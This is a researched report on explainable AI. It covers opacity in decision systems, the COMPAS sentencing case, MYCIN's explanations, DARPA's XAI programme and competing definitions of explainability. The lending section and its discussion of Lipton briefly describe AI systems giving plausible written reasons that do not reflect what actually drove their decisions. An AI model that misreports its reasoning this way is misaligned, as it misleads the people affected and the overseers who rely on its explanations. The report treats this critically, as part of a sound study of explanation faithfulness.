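# Explainable AI and the principle of explainability in AI ethics guidelines

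## How did black-box decision systems give rise to explainable AI?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial intelligence research that develops methods and models to give people understandable details of, or reasons for, what an AI system does. It deals mostly with black-box systems, which make decisions in ways the people concerned cannot follow because the process is secret, too complex, or both. Banks use automated decision systems to grant or refuse loans, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Explainability is also a principle in AI ethics guidelines, which governments, companies and professional bodies have published in large numbers, many since 2018. The research is much older than the guidelines. One of the earliest programs that could explain itself on request gave medical advice in the 1970s, but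 the systems that now worry legislators cannot explain themselves this way.

### How a system learns to decide

Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 past loans. Each record lists the borrower's features, which are inputs such as income or the number of missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm starts with a formula whose weights are arbitrary. It applies the formula to the past borrowers, measures how far the results are from the actual outcomes, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats these steps until the error stops falling. The formula with its final weights is the model.

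A very simple model might put the chance of default at 5 per cent, plus 4 points for each missed payment, minus 1 point for each £10,000 of income. An applicant with three missed payments and an income of £30,000 gets a score of 5 + 12 − 3, or 14 per cent. The lender must also choose a threshold above which to refuse loans. If the threshold is 12 per cent, this applicant is refused. With one fewer missed payment, the score would be 10 per cent and the lender would approve the loan. Anyone who can do this arithmetic can see why the loan was refused, and can argue about whether a missed payment should add 4 points.

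A neural network repeats the same kind of arithmetic many times. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. Each layer of units passes its results to the next. A small network with ten features, two layers of 100 units and a single output already has 11,100 weights, and large modern networks have billions. As before, the algorithm learns by adjusting every weight slightly until the errors on past cases stop shrinking.

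The owner of such a network could print every weight and calculate an applicant's score by hand, yet still be unable to explain the score to the applicant. With a list of rules, a reader can find the rule that applied to the case and ignore the others, but in a network almost every weight affects almost every score. Nobody assigned the units in the middle layers a meaning in advance. The effect of a missed payment may also depend on all the other features at once, so that it raises one applicant's score sharply and barely changes another's.

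### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

Complexity of this sort is only one way a decision system can be opaque to the people it affects. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a company protects a trade secret or a state agency fears that people will game the system. The second is lack of technical skill, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill that most people subject to a decision never learned. The third is machine learning itself. An algorithm adjusts thousands of weights to fit its data, whether or not people can understand the result, so even specialists with full access may be unable to say why a given input produced a given output.

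Disclosure or an auditor with a right of access can address secrecy, while education or someone who can translate can address a lack of technical skill. Explanation methods are mainly suited to complexity, because they are meant to reduce a computation that nobody can follow in full to something a person can understand. They can also help people without technical skill if the explanation is written for them rather than for engineers. They do little against secrecy on their own, because explaining a model requires access to its internals, or at least the freedom to feed it inputs and observe the outputs, and a company can refuse both. But they could allow such a company to give a defendant or a borrower reasons without revealing the formula.

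### COMPAS and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

A court in Wisconsin considered the use of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. The company Northpointe designed it to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment, and its use later spread to sentencing. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

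Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The report that gave the judge these scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether a person should go to prison. The prosecution nevertheless pointed to them at the hearing, and Judge Scott Horne cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

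Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. A defendant in Wisconsin has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose calculation was a trade secret. In the state Supreme Court's July 2016 ruling, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the court that Loomis had his scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers on file, including twelve arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. He could dispute any answer that was wrong.

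Loomis could not learn how COMPAS weighted each answer or combined the answers into a score. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing judge did not know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis contended that the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the state answered that it only compared men with men and women with women. Neither side could prove its claim, because only Northpointe knew how COMPAS used a defendant's sex.

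Bradley held that Loomis had seen enough. In the precedents he relied on, judges had used reports that the defendant never got to read, but Loomis had the same copy as the judge and could dispute the result with other evidence. This argument addresses errors in a score's inputs but not errors in how the formula weighs them. A borrower can confirm that she missed three payments without knowing whether each one lowered her score by 4 points or 40. Similarly, Loomis could verify his twelve arrests but could not show that the formula gave them too much weight.

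The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Each report with a COMPAS score must also carry warnings to the judge, including that Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs factors, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because Horne had said afterwards that he would have imposed the same one without the scores. In 2017 the United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

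Such warnings are useful because they make judges aware that they do not know how the score was produced, but they do not explain it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote in a separate opinion that her own court was in the same position. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked, and "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court turned it down. Abrahamson thought this was a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get".

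Two months before the ruling, journalists had shown how much outsiders can learn about a system without seeing its inner workings. The American newsroom ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014, and matched the scores of defendants awaiting trial with their later criminal records. It published its findings in May 2016 in *Machine Bias* and its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS labels scores from 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica set its threshold between 4 and 5 and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

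| Rating and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |

Of the black defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent had a medium or high rating (805 of 1,795), compared with 23 per cent of the white defendants who did not reoffend (349 of 1,488). The opposite error was more common among white defendants. Of those who did reoffend, 48 per cent had a low rating, compared with 28 per cent of the black defendants who reoffended. Northpointe rejected the analysis. The same counts can also be read more favourably to the company. Among defendants with a medium or high rating, 63 per cent of the black group and 59 per cent of the white group reoffended, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for both. Both readings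 can hold because 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants were arrested again. When the underlying rates differ this much, a rating that is about equally reliable for two groups will usually produce different false alarm rates.

ProPublica also fitted its own model to the scores to see what affected them. According to the model, a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no earlier offences and no later arrest had about an 18 per cent chance of a medium or high rating. For a black man with the same characteristics, the chance was about 26 per cent, which is the source of the much-quoted "45 percent more likely". Youth had a larger effect than race, as being under 25 would have raised the white man's chance to about 45 per cent.

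This kind of analysis can show that a pattern exists, but not what causes it. Race was not among the 137 questions behind Northpointe's product, so something that correlates with race must have raised the scores, and ProPublica could not tell what. Shortly before publication, Northpointe disclosed that its formula included education and employment, but it did not disclose the calculations. Tim Brennan, one of the company's founders, told the reporters that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. The use of such items is a plausible explanation for the disparity, but nobody outside the company could test it.

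COMPAS was a black box primarily because its owner kept the formula secret. The justices' unanswered questions suggest that a lack of technical skill added to the problem. Outsiders could not judge whether the formula was too complex to follow, but Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with just four features (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did, which hints that a complex formula was unnecessary. Loomis therefore needed disclosure more than an explanation method. The case still became a standard example in the literature on explainable AI because a person lost his liberty partly on the basis of a number that no one in the courtroom could explain.

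### MYCIN, a program that could replay its rules

Forty years earlier, a computer program called MYCIN could explain its advice line by line. A group at Stanford University developed it to advise doctors on infections. It prompted doctors for patient details and laboratory results, inferred which organism was probably causing the infection and recommended drugs. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists. One of its rules was that a negative Gram stain (a standard laboratory test) and a round shape are together strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that an organism belongs to the genus *Neisseria*.

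The explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed MYCIN's current rule in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group's retrospective chapter, recounts that members noticed at their weekly meetings that the same display in English would show a doctor why the program was asking a question. A 1973 essay by Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a program for kidney failure at M.I.T., persuaded them that this was important, because experts could use and correct such a program only if it gave reasons in terms a physician could understand. Randall Davis then turned RULE into two commands, WHY and HOW.

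WHY and HOW both depended on the way MYCIN reasoned. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by looking up the rules that could establish it. When a rule called for a fact the program did not have, finding that fact became a new goal, which it pursued through further rules or by asking the doctor. As it worked, it kept a tree of its goals, recording the rules it had tried for each one, whether they had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. MYCIN answered WHY by moving up this tree and HOW by moving down it.

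*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session that shows how MYCIN explained its reasoning. When the program displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY. The program responds that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It lists the findings already established (a negative Gram stain, a rod shape, an ability to grow with or without oxygen) and prints the rest of the rule, which states that if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence for the family Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor types WHY again, and the program responds that the category is needed to identify the organism. When the doctor types HOW to check the finding about oxygen, the program cites another rule and that rule's certainty. For the Gram stain, it displays "You said so" and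 the number of the question.

MYCIN could use the same record to explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by looking up the rules that would have led there and reporting which condition had blocked them. The doctor read a translation of the actual rule the program was applying, so the explanation was unlikely to differ from the reasoning.

MYCIN could quote a rule but could not justify it, because the rules left out the medical mechanism that connected the conditions to the conclusion. Doctors could fill this gap from their own knowledge, but William Clancey found that students could not when he tried to teach with the system. MYCIN also misinterpreted questions, since a short question can mean four or five things depending on what the person asking already knows. When the group surveyed 200 physicians some years later, good explanations came out as the most important requirement for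 a computer consultant. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* says that doctors have to understand the advice because they bear moral and legal responsibility for acting on it, a reason that applies well beyond medicine.

Learned models lost this ability because they have no comparable chain of reasons to replay. Specialists supplied MYCIN's rules in terms that other specialists used, so the record of a consultation was already close to an explanation. A neural network's record consists of multiplications and additions, using numbers that came from fitting data. Translating it into English gives a very long description of arithmetic. In the 1990s researchers began trying to recover rules from networks after training. This was an early form of what this report will call a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces afterwards.

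### Where the name came from

The phrase "explainable AI" arose from work on Full Spectrum Command, a 2004 training game for the US Army that used no neural networks. The player commanded about 120 simulated infantrymen by giving orders to platoons, and the software broke each order into smaller tasks. An order to clear a building became one task for the squad that secured the perimeter and another for the squads that went in, and the second task was divided by floor and then by room. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) reported that so many steps lay between an order and what a soldier did that players might feel their orders had no effect, or blame the software for their own mistakes.

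To remedy this, they built a component called "Explainable AI (XAI)", modelled partly on MYCIN. In the review after a mission, the player could stop the replay, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what his platoon was doing. The system also marked key events on a timeline. Developers had written all of the soldiers' behaviour by hand, in code that people could have read, but it had still grown too intricate for users to follow.

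A follow-on project ran into a problem that would return with learned models, which was that the software did not record the reasons for its behaviour. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane et al., 2006) gives the example of a team that throws a grenade into a room before entering it. If the programmers have coded this as a fixed sequence, the software contains the two actions but not their purpose, so an explanation component cannot retrieve it. Someone can add the reason by hand, but they must then update the explanation whenever the behaviour changes, or the two will no longer match.

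The term "explainable AI" is older than the programme of that name at DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, although writers on the subject sometimes credit DARPA with the term. DARPA announced the programme in 2016, twelve years after the Army game. Core and colleagues stated that van Lent's team had coined the term, but van Lent was one of their co-authors, so the claim is not independent, and an earlier use may yet turn up. DARPA attached the name to machine learning and put a large research budget behind it.

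The agency had also funded work on explanations before. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), which described how MYCIN produced explanations, lists a contract from ARPA, the agency's earlier name, among its funding sources.

### The DARPA programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA's motive was military. By the mid-2010s neural networks had overtaken older methods at recognising images and speech, and the armed forces expected to work alongside such systems. An analyst who receives an alert from one has to decide whether to act on it, and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle has to know when to rely on it and when to step in. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) explains that, in the agency's view, the methods that performed best, especially neural networks, tended to be the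 hardest to explain, while models that people could read, such as short decision trees, tended to be less accurate. DARPA wanted systems that ordinary users could understand, trust to the right degree and manage, with little or no loss of performance.

The programme opened in August 2016 with a call for proposals, and the research ran for four years from May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems. Seven came from universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Oregon State, Rutgers, Texas A&M, UCLA and the University of Texas at Dallas) and four from companies and research institutes (Charles River Analytics, PARC, Raytheon BBN and SRI International). Each had to produce a model and an interface to present explanations to users. Five teams worked on data analysis, where a person must decide which of a system's findings in images, video or text deserve attention. Three worked on autonomous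 systems, and three worked on both.

A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation rather than building an AI system, on the view that engineers would otherwise build whatever seemed clear to them. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw evaluation. Teams had to compare people who did a task with explanations to people who did the same task without them. This was an advance on MYCIN and the Army game, whose builders had good reasons to think that explanations would help but had reported few measurements of whether they did.

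The teams took three technical approaches. Some altered neural networks so that they would learn features a person could name, or would produce an explanation along with the answer. Others used models with a more readable structure from the start. A third group left the black box unchanged and inferred a simpler, approximate model from its inputs and outputs. ProPublica's reporters had done much the same with COMPAS, though for a different purpose and with public records instead of unrestricted access to the system. None of the three approaches addresses secrecy. Unlike Loomis, DARPA could assume that the builder of a system wanted its users to understand it.

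### An official concern in 2026

Legislators still treat opacity as an unsolved problem. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, names the black box among the features that make AI a novel and serious risk to human rights. The committee wrote that it is not clear why AI systems produce the results they do. It added that, more basically, people often do not know that AI is being used in a way that affects them, so they will not think to ask for an explanation. Its examples include the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that single out workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

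The committee had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its finding is strong evidence of official concern, but it is a judgement based on testimony and does not measure how opaque any particular system is. The members asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. They also objected that companies that develop AI can pass legal liability on to the organisations that deploy it, although those organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot a fault. The Wisconsin courts were in a similar position, because they were responsible for sentences in which COMPAS had played a part, but only people at Northpointe could have told them how it worked.

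## What is an explainable model, and what is it for?

Researchers broadly agree that an explainable model is one that people can understand. They disagree about who needs to understand it, how much they need to understand, and whether the explanation has to be true. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as "an ill-defined concept". Without an agreed definition, a lender, for example, can pick one that its model already meets.

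### Models that people can read, and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly, like the lender's formula for default risk based on missed payments and income. When nobody can follow a model this way, people have to rely on post-hoc explanations.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observes that the same equation can be either the model that makes a decision or an approximation of that model. Its example is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. If a lender decides loans with a logistic regression, the regression's weights are the reasons for a refusal. But if the lender uses a neural network, and an analyst later fits a regression to imitate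 it, the weights are only an estimate of the reasons. That estimate may be good on average and still wrong for a particular applicant.

Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but this matters little for a model with millions of weights, because the calculations would take a person too long by almost any standard. It matters more for decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree may have thousands of branches even if each case passes through only ten questions, so a person could check any one decision without being able to keep the whole tree in mind.

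A model is decomposable if someone can say in words what each input, weight and step means. The lender's formula is decomposable, but it would not be if an engineer replaced income with a quantity made by combining and rescaling six other figures. Even a weight with a plain meaning can mislead a reader who sees it alone. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

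Lipton's remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, such as the lender's formula, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best set of weights. They have no such proof for modern neural networks. A model can be transparent in this sense even if nobody can understand the finished model, as with a linear model that has 100,000 features.

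Later writers adopted Lipton's terms but changed them. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, apply algorithmic transparency mainly to the path from a model's input to its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does the same. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also treat the three senses as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. This seems doubtful, because a person could calculate the output of a very small neural network by hand without knowing what its middle units stand for.

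Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to match a network's accuracy, while the network can use raw inputs that people recognise. Anyone who calls a model interpretable should therefore say in what sense they mean it.

### One decision or the whole model

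A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers how the model behaves overall. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use the reasons a lender rejected a particular application as an example of a local explanation, and the main features that govern how galaxies form as an example of a global one. They expected people to need local explanations to justify specific decisions, and global ones for science or detecting bias.

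ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS was a global post-hoc explanation. It estimated how age and race affected scores across a Florida county, but Eric Loomis would have needed to know why he himself had received a high score. The lender's formula provides both kinds of explanation, because it shows how all applicants are treated and, with one applicant's figures filled in, how that applicant's result was reached.

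Local explanations of a neural network do not necessarily add up to a global one. Lipton discusses maps that highlight the parts of an image where a change would most affect the network's output. Altering a single pixel can produce a very different map. Similarly, an explanation of why one applicant was refused may be a poor guide to why another was, even if the two look alike. Global explanations have the opposite weakness, since a feature that hardly matters on average may have been decisive in a particular case.

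### Who has to understand, and does the explanation have to be true?

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's page on its research programme, sets two aims. The techniques should produce more explainable models while keeping a high level of accuracy, and they should enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The first aim uses the word "explainable" without defining it, so most of the definition has to come from the second. Because trust should be appropriate, an explanation also succeeds if it leads an operator to stop relying on a bad system.

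*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a DARPA briefing for prospective bidders, describes an end user who depends on the system's decisions, recommendations or actions and has to manage it. This user wants to know why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. An analyst, a drone operator or a judge who consults COMPAS fits this description. Loomis does not, because he was the defendant and did not manage the system. A system could therefore meet DARPA's definition without anyone giving the defendant a reason.

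Barredo Arrieta and colleagues criticised DARPA's wording for covering only understanding and trust, and not other purposes such as fairness. They added an audience to a dictionary definition of explanation, because the details people need, and the point at which those details become clear, depend on who receives them. They define an explainable AI as one that, given an audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". On this view, calling a system explainable requires saying for whom. A statistician may find a logistic regression clear from its weights, while an applicant may need a picture.

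*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) observes that the law does not necessarily require fully personalised explanations and that they may be addressed to an "average" patient or customer. A lender could therefore meet the legal standard with an explanation that a particular borrower does not understand.

The definition from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues does not explicitly require the details or reasons to be true. Elsewhere in the survey, they associate explainability with an account that is both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the system that made the decision, but they omitted "accurate" from the final definition. A company could therefore claim to meet the definition with a plausible but false explanation. A critic could object that false reasons do not make a system's functioning clear, but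 would find little in the wording to support that objection.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability even more broadly, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This covers both readable models and post-hoc explanations. They also propose a way to test interpretability, in which researchers show people an explanation and a new case, then ask them to predict the model's output or to say what would have to change for the output to be different. An explanation that people found appealing but that didn't help them do either would fail the test.

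Truth has its own place in the scheme of Phillips and colleagues, who propose four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, whatever their quality.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
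- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which people designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy corresponds to what most researchers call faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. It is separate from the accuracy of the decision, so a system can wrongly refuse a loan and still explain accurately how it reached that decision. The principle on knowledge limits is unusual because it deals with when a system should decline to answer. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird identification program, which should return no species for a photograph of an apple or of a bird too blurred to recognise.

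The current international definition comes from TS 6254, a technical specification published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2025). Under this definition, a system is explainable if it "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for what it does. Like the definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, it refers to an audience. However, it does not distinguish explainability from interpretability, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive quality of the model and explainability as something the model actively does.

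ISO/IEC also distinguish explainability from transparency, which they define as communicating appropriate information about a system, including its data, limitations and design choices. Lipton had used "transparent" for a model that people can read. These two meanings can cause confusion. If a company publishes a full account of its training data and testing but people cannot read its model, the system is transparent in the ISO/IEC sense but not in Lipton's.

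TS 6254 also separates two meanings of "black box". A system is a closed box if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, as COMPAS was to the Wisconsin courts. It is an opaque box if it does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form, as with a neural network that has millions of weights, even if its owner publishes them all. A system can be both.

### Three ways to refuse a loan

The definitions give different results when applied to the same decision. Suppose an applicant has missed three payments and earns £30,000. One lender publishes the simple formula, which puts the risk of default at 14 per cent, and refuses the loan because the risk exceeds its 12 per cent threshold. Another uses a neural network, which puts the risk at 20 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the average applicant. Its software adds a bar chart showing feature attribution, which assigns each feature a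 share of the responsibility for the output. Of the 12-point difference, the chart attributes 9 points to missed payments, 5 to a short credit history and minus 2 to income. An employee at a third lender pastes the application into a chatbot, which recommends refusal and writes that three missed payments suggest the applicant is struggling with existing debts.

| Definition | Published formula | Network with chart | Chatbot with written reasons |
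|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA: accurate, and users understand, trust appropriately and manage it | If it predicts well enough | If tests with users show it | If tests with users show it |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: clear to a given audience | Yes, for anyone who can do the sums | Yes, for people who can read the chart | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Lipton: simulatable | Yes | No | No |
| Lipton: decomposable | Yes | No | No |
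| Lipton: algorithmically transparent | Yes | No | No |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: understandable to a human | Yes | Yes, if it helps people predict outputs | Yes on the wording, but could fail their tests |
| Phillips and colleagues: explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phillips and colleagues: meaningful | Yes, for most people | Depends on the reader | Yes |
| Phillips and colleagues: explanation accuracy | Yes | Unknown without testing | Unknown without testing |
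| Phillips and colleagues: knowledge limits | No | Only with added safeguards | Only if it declines doubtful cases |
| ISO/IEC: audience can comprehend the reasons | Yes | Yes, if the audience can read the chart | Yes, at least as a justification |

The published formula does best, but it does not meet every definition. It gives a default risk of minus 5 per cent for an applicant with no missed payments and an income of £100,000. This is impossible, but the formula does not flag it, so the lender would have to add a rule on when not to use the score. The formula might also be less accurate than DARPA's definition requires, though the other definitions do not require accuracy. DARPA expected readable models to predict less well, but Gunning's chart of this trade-off marks the explainability scale "notional", so it illustrates an expectation rather than measured results. Phillips and colleagues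 note that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that such a trade-off is necessary.

For the network, the main uncertainty is whether missed payments contributed 9 of the 12 points. The chart would look just as convincing even if the true figure were 3, and neither the applicant nor the employee who passes the chart on can tell whether it is correct.

TS 6254 distinguishes a rationale, which is the information on which the system based its decision, from a justification, which is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it had any influence. In the chatbot's case, three missed payments could justify a refusal even if the chatbot had based it on the applicant's postcode. ISO/IEC count the expression of either as an explanation, so the chatbot's written reasons would qualify.

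Lipton described an earlier version of this problem in 2016. In an experimental system, one model chose actions and a second model put the strategy into words. Researchers had trained the second model to produce explanations like those of human players, so these, "however plausible they appear", might not describe the first model's decisions. Lipton also cites evidence that when people attribute admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership, the explanation can disguise racial or gender discrimination. A definition that accepts any sufficient reason would accept such decisions, whether a person or a chatbot made them.

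### What people want explanations for

Many systems do not need to be explainable. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention software that sorts post or helps aircraft avoid collisions. They argue that explanations are unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if engineers have studied the problem and tested the system so thoroughly that people trust it despite its imperfections.

They argue that the need arises when the people who build a system cannot fully specify what they want from it. A lender can instruct an algorithm to minimise errors in predicting default, but it cannot list every form of unfairness it would find unacceptable. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as doubt about a missile's position, which can be quantified in a way that an unstated requirement cannot.

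Lipton's paper gives a hospital example of how this can go wrong. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would withhold the treatment that had kept these patients alive. The model had correctly learned the pattern in its training data, so testing its accuracy on similar records would not reveal the problem, but a doctor who could see that it lowered the predicted risk for asthma might notice at once.

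In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada gave four reasons for wanting explanations: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. A lender may have to justify a refusal to an applicant. An explanation can help a hospital control risk by finding the asthma problem before it uses the model, and a developer can then improve the model by correcting it. A biologist might examine a model of health data to discover clues to the cause of a disease.

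Barredo Arrieta and colleagues went into more detail in their survey, which found nine goals in the literature and matched each to the people most likely to have it. The table below groups these people into those a system makes decisions about, professional users such as doctors, developers (including product owners) and regulators. It leaves out managers, whom the survey also lists. The last column shows how many works the survey cites for each goal.

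| Goal | What people hope to get | Main audiences | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Knowledge of how the model relates inputs to outputs | All four | 111 |
| Transferability | An idea of where else the model would work | Professional users, developers | 50 |
| Accessibility | A way for non-specialists to take part in development | People decided about, developers | 31 |
| Confidence | Evidence that the model is stable and reliable | Professional users, developers, regulators | 15 |
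| Fairness | Signs of bias | People decided about, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Assurance that the model will act as intended | People decided about, professional users | 9 |
| Interactivity | A chance to question and adjust the model | People decided about, professional users | 8 |
| Causality | Clues to cause and effect | Professional users, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Knowledge of what the model has captured from its data | People decided about, regulators | 1 |

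Trust was central to DARPA's programme, but only nine works are listed under that goal. Fourteen are listed under fairness, which concerned Loomis and ProPublica, and 50 under transferability, which mostly interests specialists. These counts cover what researchers had written by 2019. They suggest that researchers had paid more attention to the needs of people like themselves, but they do not measure what patients or borrowers wanted.

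One person can also need different explanations at different times. ISO/IEC give the example of a judge who, when deciding whether to use a bail risk tool, needs to know how it generally behaves. When a defendant is in court, the same judge wants to know how far to rely on that defendant's score. A global explanation would help with the first decision and a local one with the second.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) identifies three ways an explanation can help someone who has received an unfavourable decision. It can help them understand the decision. It can support contestability, the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. It can also offer recourse, a way to change their circumstances and get a better decision next time. Loomis wanted to contest his score. Recourse would have been little use to him, since he could not undo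 his past arrests.

### When the goals conflict

Recourse and contestability can require different explanations of the same refusal. In an example based on Górski's, a bank's model refuses a loan to a man of 55. His age contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection, and he would have got the loan at 50 or younger. He cannot become younger, so an explanation designed for recourse might advise him to cancel some credit cards. Doing so could get him the loan, but the explanation would not tell him that his age had counted against him, which he would need to know to challenge the bank for discrimination.

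TS 6254 allows explanations of this kind. It states that an explanation for an end user can focus on inputs the user controls, and can put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is sensible advice for a borrower who just wants a loan, but it also gives the bank a respectable reason to leave out the most damaging fact. The bank could give the man both pieces of information, though doing so would be less convenient for the bank.

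Recourse can also conflict with the lender's interest in accurate predictions. Lipton describes how people can raise their American credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This lowers the ratio of their debt to their available credit but does not make them more able to repay. If enough people do this, the score becomes a worse guide to who will repay. To avoid this, the lender would have to recommend changes that make borrowers better able to repay, and a model that has only learned which features accompany default cannot identify those changes.

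Explanations may also reveal more than a system's owner wants to disclose. Phillips and colleagues warn that explanations that are harmless individually may together expose a company's proprietary methods. Limiting explanations to protect trade secrets would mainly affect the people with the least access, such as borrowers who need a reason for a decision, because regulators can still examine the system in confidence.

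Winning doctors' trust can also conflict with protecting patients' health. A hospital might choose a simple model because doctors recognise its reasoning, even though a less readable model would save more patients. Lipton wanted people who give up accuracy for readability to check that they have a good reason, and are not merely accommodating a profession's suspicion of new methods. He did not argue that the hospital should always choose the less readable model.

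### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2017) argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers in explainable AI have mostly relied on their own idea of a good explanation. He thought this was risky because the experts who best understand a model are badly placed to judge whether an explanation would help a layperson. He proposed studying how people explain things in everyday life instead, and surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

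Miller found that people want contrastive explanations. When they ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. The applicant with three missed payments and an income of £30,000 might ask why the lender refused him instead of approving him. The published formula shows that he would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. This is a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

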